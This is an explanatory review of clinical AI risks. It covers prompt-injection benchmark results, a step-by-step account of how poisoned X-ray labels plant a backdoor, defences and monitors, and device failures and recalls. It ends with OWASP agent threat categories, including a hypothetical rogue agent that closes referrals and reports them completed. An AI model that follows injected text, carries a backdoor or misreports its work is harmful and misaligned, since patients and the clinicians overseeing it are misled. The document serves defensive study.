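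Most tests of newer models have used general office and programming tasks. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. On the legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2.

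Newer models are not reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. The competition's organisers concluded that a model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability. A weak model can look safe because it overlooks the attacker's text, which is how *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* explains one of its lower rates.

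A model can also resist an attack and still fail at its task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates in *INFUSE*, at 8.4%, but its task score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A hospital assistant that behaved like this would rarely follow the attacker's instructions, but it would leave much of its work undone, and the effect on the ward would be closer to an outage.

A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each document has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 200 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

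### How data poisoning works

Unlike prompt injection, which needs new text for each attack, data poisoning needs only access to the training data at some point before the developer trains the model. Suppose a company is building a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. It collects images from dozens of hospitals, and each image has a label stating whether the patient had pneumonia.

1. The bad samples enter. A technician at one hospital adds a few hundred X-rays of patients with pneumonia, each with a small mark in one corner and the label "healthy". This takes no hacking, because contributing images is the technician's job.
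2. The model learns a false rule. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. For the altered images, the easiest way to match them is to treat the mark as a sign of health. The model keeps this rule, called a backdoor, alongside the correct rules it has learned from the other images.
3. The model passes its tests. The company measures accuracy on images it has set aside. Few or none of them carry the mark, so the backdoor stays inactive and the score is as good as it would otherwise have been.
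4. The fault appears in use. When an X-ray with the mark arrives, the program reports healthy lungs, and the error looks like any other missed diagnosis.

Some developers refine language models with ratings from doctors, and a dishonest rater can reward bad advice. Hospitals may train a model jointly by sharing model updates instead of patient data, which protects privacy but prevents them from examining a dishonest partner's data. Someone at a vendor could also poison a general medical model before hospitals adapt it for their own use. A hospital that builds its own tools is still vulnerable, because its own insiders could poison the model and it usually starts from someone else's.

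Accuracy tests can miss poisoning even when the trigger is a type of patient rather than an artificial mark. Suppose a test set contains 100 cancers, four of them in the group that the attacker has targeted. A sound model finds 90 of the 100. A poisoned model that misses three more in the targeted group finds 87. That difference could easily be chance, even though the poisoned model misses at least three of the group's four cancers. Testing each group separately would help, but four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

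### What the 2026 analysis of poisoning found

Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. In these studies, 100 to 500 poisoned samples were often sufficient to create a backdoor, and the attacks typically succeeded on at least 60% of inputs containing the backdoor's trigger. For the kind of network that reads scans, the success rate was 70% to 95%.

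Abtahi illustrates the problem with a radiology model trained on a million images, of which an insider has poisoned 250, or 0.025%. An inspector who checked 1,000 images at random would have only a 22% chance of finding a poisoned one, and might mistake it for an ordinary labelling error. If all 250 came from a hospital that contributed 20,000 images, they would make up 1.25% of its contribution. An image drawn at random from that hospital's images would therefore be fifty times as likely to be poisoned as one drawn from the whole collection.

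The 999,750 good images may not cancel the effect of 250 bad ones. Abtahi attributes this to repetition. Developers usually pass the whole collection through the model three to five times, so it processes bad samples 750 to 1,250 times, however many good ones there are. Repetition does not fully explain the effect, because the good images are repeated just as often. The good images must also contain no evidence against the false pattern. If the corner mark appears only on poisoned X-rays, the model has no examples from which to learn that the mark is meaningless. Adding another million good images without the mark would not change that, so the number of bad samples matters more than their share.

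That reasoning also suggests that the finding may fail when the attacker uses no artificial mark. Suppose the attacker wants the model to miss lung cancer in older women. The good images will include many correctly labelled cancers in older women, and these will counteract the bad images. The share of bad images then matters again, and 250 may be far too few. Abtahi's hypothetical example, in which the model misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups, is of this harder kind. The experiments with artificial triggers do not establish that such an attack would work with so few images.

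The evidence has other limits. Abtahi bases the claim that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough chiefly on a 2025 preprint about language models by Souly and colleagues and, for images, on a 2019 paper about backdoors in image classifiers. Most of the underlying experiments used standard research datasets, including some medical images. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while healthcare increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion, and Abtahi acknowledges that the extrapolation needs testing. None of these studies attacked a clinical system in use. The finding is strong enough to rule out the argument that a dataset is safe because it is huge, but it does not support a rule that 250 samples will corrupt any medical model.

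Abtahi estimates that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and that detection could take years in jointly trained models or organ allocation. These estimates are expert judgements, since there are no documented clinical cases from which to measure the delay. They are plausible partly because the errors resemble known inequalities in care, so staff can attribute them to those inequalities rather than to poisoning. Privacy law also slows detection. US and European rules allow hospitals to analyse records for security under certain conditions, but many avoid searching for patterns across identifiable patients because they fear breaking the rules.

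In the most elaborate of Abtahi's eight scenarios, an organised group pays 200 to 500 people to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and tell doctors scripted stories. AI scribes record the stories accurately, and the health system later trains its other models on the notes. Abtahi labels the scenario hypothetical, gives it low confidence and notes that it has no precedent. Hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for more than a year, and the health system would have to train on its own notes. The scenario does expose a real gap. Nobody checks whether the patient told the truth, so a scribe can work perfectly and still pass on false data.

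### Defences and their limits

Developers can defend against prompt injection by separating trusted from untrusted text. They can tell the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document, or use a second model to remove suspicious passages first. Lee, Jang and Choi tested simple versions of both. The ranking instruction cut severe harm from document attacks from 7.8% to 1.6% in one large general model, but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% in a small medical one. No combination of defences brought severe harm from direct attacks below 50.7% in any model. The combined defences also made one medical model wrongly refuse 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16.0%. These were lightweight research defences, and commercial ones may do better. In the research that Hauke and colleagues review, input filters catch 60% to 80% of attempts, and more elaborate designs stop up to 95%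 of the attacks they were built for but miss some new ones.

Developers can close some attack routes completely by changing the software around the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* describes a redesigned system whose server no longer puts anything from certain browser-supplied fields into the model's instructions, so the testers could run that type of attack only on the old version. Attacks through letters and notes are harder to block because the system has to read these documents to summarise them.

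To detect manipulation, Hauke and colleagues ran the letter and Gemma's answer through Gemma a second time. Another program translated the model's internal activity during this pass into plain language, and a separate model checked that text for signs of manipulation. This caught 90% to 98% of the cases in which the attack suppressed diagnoses, while the same check on the finished answer caught 2% to 4%. The method raised a false alarm on about one clean letter in 50. But it caught only 7 of the 50 cases in which forged markers steered the model to nifedipine, the version of the attack that had worked every time. It also needs a great deal of extra computing, and nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

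Restricting what a system can do limits the damage when other defences fail. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks that redirected confidential emails to the wrong person succeeded up to 88.2% of the time. In a clinic, ordinary software could block the equivalent attack by letting an agent email only addresses already in the patient's record, even if the attacker had completely misled the model. A hospital can also give a summarising tool access to one patient at a time and require a clinician to approve every prescription. These limits make the tool less useful, and they don't prevent harm from errors in the text itself. A scribe that can only draft notes can still omit an allergy, and the clinician who approves the note may not notice.

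Developers can defend against poisoning by tracking provenance, which means recording where each training sample came from and who has changed it. If someone later discovers a dishonest contributor, the developer can find and remove that person's samples and retrain the model. Provenance tracking is less effective at preventing poisoning, because an insider's samples, such as the fake patients in the scribe scenario, would arrive through the proper channel with correct records. Hospitals that buy a finished model also seldom get to see its provenance records.

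A hospital can also run several models from different makers on the same scans, since a backdoor in one should make it disagree with the rest. Abtahi proposes looking for patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients, because single disagreements mean little. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so a department that reads 1,000 scans a week could expect 30 to 50 disagreements without any attack if the models behaved similarly. The comparison fails if the models were built from the same poisoned model or dataset, and drift can produce the same pattern as an attack. Abtahi describes the scheme as untested, with unknown costs and false alarm rates.

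Having a second copy of a model check the first takes fewer resources but is less promising. Clusmann and colleagues tried it against instructions in images, and it failed for three of their four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved most when instructed to answer ethically, which cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can test a model for such weaknesses. In tests run in June 2026, Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, examined whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a trained prediction model, patient data and a written procedure, and had to write its own code and report a score out of 100. The score combined four measurements:

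- how far the model's performance falls after small, deliberately damaging changes to the inputs;
- how well an outsider can tell whether a given patient was in the training data;
- how closely the predicted risks match what actually happens;
- how far a patient's values have to move before the prediction flips.

Three AI models each performed 18 audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 came close enough to the reference answers to get full marks every time. GPT-4o did so in 11 audits. In five others it stopped before writing a report, in one it added up the score wrongly, and in one it submitted an empty file. The 54 audits cost about $47 in computing charges.

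The agents had the formula and an outline of every attack, so the study measured whether they could carry out a known procedure, not discover an unknown weakness. They audited small statistical models that diagnose breast cancer or predict death in intensive care, not language models or image networks, and the procedure did not cover data poisoning. Eniolade points out that a perfect score for resistance to altered inputs was ambiguous, because the audited model might have been robust or the test attack might have been badly aimed. A hospital could use such an agent to repeat a routine check cheaply after every update, but it would need other tests for poisoned data and prompt injection.

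## Wrong output, drift and misuse without an attacker

Clinical AI systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. There is more evidence of these failures in real care than of attacks, including reports to regulators, recalls, patient records and lawsuits. The failures usually begin when the system receives bad data, the model makes a mistake, the patients or the software change after installation, or someone uses the product for a purpose its maker did not intend.

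### Four ways a system goes wrong

A sound program can produce wrong output if its input data is wrong. Radiotherapy planning software uses a calibration curve to convert a CT scan into tissue densities, which it uses to calculate the radiation dose. In a case reported to the FDA, someone had defined the curve incorrectly, and seven patients received more radiation than intended. A better algorithm would not have helped them, because it would have used the same incorrect densities.

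In other cases the input is adequate but the program gives a wrong answer. One product uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. It reports the pressure beyond a narrowing as a fraction of the pressure before it, and a value below about 0.8 usually means that the narrowing significantly limits blood flow. For a patient who had just had a heart attack, the first analysis gave reassuring values of 0.83 and 0.92. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient had an emergency procedure to open the arteries. It is unclear from the report whether the first result affected the patient's care. In this product, machine learning only traces the arteries and a conventional physics calculation does the rest, so an algorithm error is not necessarily an AI error.

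Language models can also make things up. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed a model's advice in Kenyan clinics and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 visits (3.4%). In one note, the clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision". In other cases, the model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

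Drift is harder to see because no single answer has to look wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are really at high risk, fell over time. This can happen even if the model recognises high-risk and other patients as accurately as before. Suppose a model catches 80% of high-risk patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1,000 patients in 10,000 are at high risk, it flags 800 of them and 900 others, so 47% of its warnings are right. If better treatment halves the number at high risk, it flags 400 of them and 950 others, and only 30% of its warnings are right. Staff who learned how far to trust the tool before the change would then trust it too much.

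A software update can suddenly change performance. In an analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone version updates. Many updates are improvements, and in another study they cite, updating a model that predicts kidney injury could reverse some of its drift. But a hospital's earlier tests were done on the old version, and the hospital may not know that the software has changed.

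The fourth mechanism is use outside the intended purpose. A heart monitor sold directly to consumers detects certain irregular rhythms but cannot detect a heart attack. Five reports to the FDA describe people who used it during a heart attack and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". That result can be correct, since the heart may keep a regular rhythm while an artery is blocked. One user, whose main coronary artery was completely blocked, delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error and pointed to the labelling, which stated the limitation, but a frightened person with chest pain is unlikely to consult it. A warning beside every normal result would be more likely to reach that person in time.

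Manufacturers and users may disagree about what went wrong. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to "user confusion" or data display problems, and said that no patient had been harmed. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

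### Automation bias

Whether a wrong output goes any further often depends on the clinician who reads it. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a randomised experiment at the University of Michigan with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time.

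A reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points, to roughly 62%.

Half of the participants also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray on which the model had based its answer. With the accurate model, the heat map increased the gain to 4.4 points. With the biased models, it sometimes highlighted something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. That should have exposed the problem, but the heat map did not restore the participants' accuracy. To use such a map, a clinician has to understand both what it shows and why the highlighted area is the wrong place to look. Regulators and vendors often rely on the clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation as a safeguard, but these clinicians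 could see part of that basis and still followed bad advice.

The experiment measured what happens when a model is wrong, not how often clinical models are wrong. Participants worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, but they had more time to think than people on a busy ward. The result is good evidence that automation bias exists and can be large, but the figure of 11.3 points is specific to this task and these models.

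### Errors in AI scribe notes

AI scribes depend heavily on clinicians checking the draft note before signing it. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at the US health system MedStar, called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering". In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he reports that MedStar's evaluations of scribes found multiple errors in each patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information from the conversation, and others included information that did not belong in the note.

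Omissions are probably the more dangerous kind, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Ratwani also cites simulation studies in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error. Three-quarters of the physicians missed it. He concludes that people are generally poor at this kind of vigilance, and that a human reader is not an adequate safeguard in every situation.

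Ratwani was speaking at a public event, and his remarks are much less informative than a published error rate. "Multiple errors" could mean two trivial slips or five serious ones, and the 75% comes from drafted messages, not from scribe notes. Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so a hospital deciding whether to use a scribe needs to know whether the signed notes are better or worse than before. The remarks still justify treating errors in drafts as routine and designing the checking step accordingly.

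### What device reports and recalls show

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports that the FDA received between 2015 and October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient. Another 4% described near misses, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation that someone noticed before the patient received it. About two-thirds described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

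Problems with data input accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%), but this figure mainly reflects faults in X-ray equipment that happens to contain AI. In 203 of the 218 reports, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly or a scan that stopped halfway. Only 15 reports described faulty data, such as an image with a missing edge, and 25 described errors by the algorithm. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

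More than half of the 43 reports of harm to patients concerned extra exposure to X-rays, typically because a scan had to be repeated. Two concerned deaths, though neither proves that AI caused one. In one, an ultrasound user had replaced the manufacturer's settings with their own, and the scan failed to show a severely leaking heart valve. In the other, an anonymous reporter blamed insulin-dosing software for lowering patients' blood sugar too fast, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events.

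Only 18 reports involved mistakes in how people used a device, but 10 of those described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device. Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to describe harm. The reporting rules may explain part of the difference. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could injure someone even if nobody was hurt, but it may never learn of a user's mistake that hurt nobody. More recent reports also seem to mention the AI itself only rarely. According to Tuoi Tre News, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115, or about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

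Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within about 15 months of authorisation. A recall is not evidence of an injury, since a company may recall a product before a fault hurts anyone.

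Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study, 2.6% of those that had one, and 7.2% of those for which public documents left this unclear. The groups also differed in other ways, so a lack of testing on patients may not fully explain the threefold difference between the first two. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for standalone software, presumably because hardware can also have faults.

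Ren and colleagues tried to separate these influences by estimating hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, a device with a given feature is twice as likely to be recalled as an otherwise similar device without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio if the statistical model is right.

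| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Unclear whether a clinical performance study existed | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The intervals are wide because 43 recalls are very few for a model with more than 30 variables, and only the result for hardware is clear. The interval for use problems runs from no effect to a tenfold increase, and the one for devices with unclear evidence includes a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues counted a feature as a risk if the probability that it raised the hazard was at least 80%, which is a lenient standard.

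The gap between tested and untested devices is also smaller after adjustment. For a typical radiology product that includes hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Some of the reduction comes from the method, which is designed to pull weakly supported effects towards zero. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but the size of that effect can't be determined from this cohort.

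Use-related problems were the most common kind among the 43 recalled devices, reported for 12, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. Among all 903 devices, software problems were more common than use-related ones. The link between reported problems and recalls is partly circular, because many of the problem reports came from safety notices in which manufacturers announce corrective action. A company issuing such a notice in Europe may be recalling the same product in the United States.

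### The Kenyan clinics

Device reports are filed after an event and seldom include how many patients received the same kind of output safely. Two studies at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, come closest to testing whether bad output harms patients. Most patients there see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. The clinics built OpenAI's GPT-4o into their records system so that clinicians could press a button to get comments on a case.

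In the first study, physicians reviewed the 1,469 visits, which took place between July and September 2024. They compared the clinician's notes from before the advice, the advice and the final notes. Of the 115 recommendations they judged actively harmful, 37 were a major concern and 78 a minor one. The most common fault was an inappropriate drug. Of the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly.

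Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. This is reassuring but limited evidence of safety, because even if 4% of such cases ended in injury, there would be a reasonable chance of seeing none among 67. The ratings are also uncertain, because one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were judgement calls in which the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

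For comparison, the reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' own notes, written before the model gave any advice, and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 9% of all visits. After the advice, the existing risk disappeared in 67 visits and diminished in another 51. The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The audit suggests that part of this gap arises because, when the model's advice supports an existing mistake, a clinician who changes nothing will seem to have followed it.

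A record review like this can establish that harmful advice occurs and gets into patients' notes, but because it had no comparison group, it cannot show whether patients would have done better without the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in a randomised trial between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. By then, the clinics had a new version that commented automatically and marked its concerns green, yellow or red, so the trial tested a slightly different product.

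The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and the busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause about one more.

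The trial's results make a large effect on short-term treatment failure unlikely in either direction, but they provide much weaker evidence about rare harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. The average would also show no difference if the tool harmed a few patients and helped as many others. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation, and its clinics had better digital systems and more regular audits than many others in the region.

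Experts reviewed 1,000 cases from the trial in which the tool had raised a red alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought their response was justified in only 284. Clinicians using this tool seem to have failed to act on good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, the opposite of what one might expect from the Michigan experiment. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but this produced no measurable improvement in patients' health over two weeks.

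### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a deployed model performing worse than its maker had stated is a sepsis warning from Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. The model scored patients' risk of sepsis from their records so that staff could treat it early. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported how it had performed in their hospital. They estimated the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. This figure is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported figures from 0.73 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

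The pandemic then brought in patients with Covid-19, a disease that was not in the model's training data. A separate study of 24 US hospitals found that sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first Covid-19 admissions. Covid-19 and bacterial sepsis produce many of the same signs, and the model could not easily distinguish them. The software had not changed, but nurses and doctors had far more alerts to handle when the pandemic was already straining them.

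In 2022, Epic released a revised model that used a different definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The revised model also depended less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Relying on those orders can make a model appear to predict sepsis when it only reflects what the doctor already suspects. The 2021 results therefore describe an old version, but they remain useful as an example of a hospital finding a problem by testing a purchased model on its own patients, which any large hospital could do. They do not show how many patients were harmed by missed or needless alerts, since doctors and nurses also look for sepsis without the model.

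### AI in a surgical navigation system

The second deployed case involves serious injuries, but AI's role in them is disputed. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the product. TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. According to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, the agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, none of them confirmed.

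At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

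Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it.

The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. The number of operations may have grown, surgeons may have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can calculate whether the risk per patient went up. The same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that ended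 in strokes, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the product.

Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of an instrument, which could be wrong because of a tracking or calibration fault even if the AI worked properly. To connect an injury to the AI, an investigator would have to find out which functions were on during the operation, what the screen displayed, where the instrument really was, and whether the surgeon relied on the display.

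## How threat categories for AI agents apply to clinical systems

With most AI scribes, scan readers and risk scores, a doctor signs the note or decides whether to treat before the software's output affects the patient. An AI agent can act without waiting for a doctor. Security specialists have responded with lists of threats specific to agents, including the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. These lists draw mainly on experience with office and programming software, so they only partly fit hospitals.

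### What changes when a system can act

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its inbox. The agent reads letters and patients' messages, looks things up in the records, answers simple questions and sends refill requests to a pharmacy. It therefore holds credentials, the passwords or digital keys to the clinic's systems. It has tools, such as a function that sends a refill request, and a memory, so that on Friday it can use what a patient wrote on Tuesday. It may also exchange messages with other agents, such as the pharmacy's.

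These abilities make familiar weaknesses more dangerous. Qi, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that a prompt injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent disclose data or do something irreversible. An agent can also act on its own earlier errors. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues describe a loop in which hostile text alters an agent's reasoning, the agent changes something outside itself, and that change influences its later decisions. For example, a forged letter might lead a clinical agent to enter a wrong dose on a patient's medication list. When the agent consults the list a month later to prepare a refill, the dose looks like any other entry, and nothing on the list links it to the letter.

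An agent can skip the human stage on the five-stage path from fault to harm, going straight from wrong behaviour by the AI (stage two) to a decision that affects care (stage four). The clinic can restore the human stage by requiring a clinician to approve each refill. That helps only if the clinician checks the refill before approving it, and the Michigan experiment on biased models suggests that many would follow a wrong recommendation.

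The researcher Simon Willison offers a rough test of how exposed an agent is. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, he warns that a single injected instruction can make an agent steal data if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The inbox agent's ordinary job involves all three. Meta has turned the idea into a rule that an agent working without human approval may have at most two of these properties. The clinic could comply by letting the agent read letters and records but having a person send every message. However, the rule only addresses data theft, and an agent that could not send anything outside the clinic could still enter a wrong dose in the record.

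### The OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance. It released the agent list on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a starting point for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents, and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The list's leaders included John Sotiropoulos, then at the IT company Kainos, and Keren Katz of the security company Tenable. OWASP says the review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

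This is a broad group, but many contributors work for companies that sell security for agents. It also had little visible input from medicine. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists banks, Airbus and the pest-control company Rentokil among the organisations that took part in the consultation, but no hospital or health regulator.

OWASP designed the list to help organisations decide what to protect against, but also uses it to label events afterwards. Its round-up of exploits and incidents for the third quarter of 2026 matches each entry to this list and to a companion list for applications built on language models. The companion list covers more of the failures that can occur without an agent. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the companion list in September, along with a standard for controlling agents.

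Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the agent list, that the categories "are not theoretical risks". They gave examples for six of the ten categories, and none of the examples was clinical. Some were weaknesses rather than attacks with known victims. In one, hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose data, a flaw Microsoft has since patched. Another was a demonstration by a security company.

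The evidence had grown by June 2026, when Help Net Security reported that a later OWASP review had linked nearly every category to documented software flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports. But 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked were tools for writing software. Their risks may differ from those of a hospital's inbox agent, which may never need to run code but has to read letters from unknown senders throughout the day.

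In the table below, the notetaker is a real case and the other clinical examples are invented. The last column gives the evidence from healthcare for each example, along with any relevant incidents from outside healthcare.

| OWASP category | Plain meaning | Clinical example | Failure group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its task with an attacker's | Hidden text in a letter makes an agent leave a diagnosis out of a summary | Manipulated inputs | Test on a language model reading real discharge letters |
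| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Asked to remove old entries from a medication list, an agent deletes current prescriptions | Manipulated inputs or no attacker | Scenario only |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts with access that it, or its user, should not have | A former doctor's AI notetaker joins and records a hospital meeting | Exposed patient data | Incident in Ontario |
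| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A model, tool or software package from outside brings in a fault or hostile code | A vendor installs a tampered package that copies the keys to hospitals' records | Exposed patient data or data poisoning | Scenario only, with incidents outside healthcare |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a program that nobody meant it to run | A research agent runs hostile code after reading a file from another institution | Manipulated inputs | Scenario only |
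| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in an agent's memory or reference material affects later work | A false guideline in a hospital's library changes advice to many patients | Manipulated inputs | Test on language models given misleading documents |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether someone changed them | A forged message from a "pharmacy agent" confirms a delivery that never happened | Manipulated inputs | Scenario only |
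| 8. Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected systems | After a wrong potassium result, one agent changes a drug order and another cancels an operation | Manipulated inputs or no attacker | Scenario only |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Convincing output leads a person to approve something harmful | A doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis that comes with a plausible explanation | Manipulated inputs or no attacker | Test on clinicians with biased AI models |
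| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and continues to act | An agent meant to shorten a waiting list closes referrals and reports them as completed | Usually no attacker | Scenario only, with an incident outside healthcare |

Only one of the ten examples is an incident in a hospital, and it involved a notetaker that joins meetings, which is barely an agent. Tests support three others, but none of those tests involved an agent working in a live records system. The remaining six are hypothetical scenarios.

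A hypothetical scenario can still be likely enough to plan for. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in LiteLLM, a package that many agent systems use to connect to language models. The tampered version was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. But a hospital's vendor that updated LiteLLM during those three hours would have installed the backdoor without making any unusual mistake.

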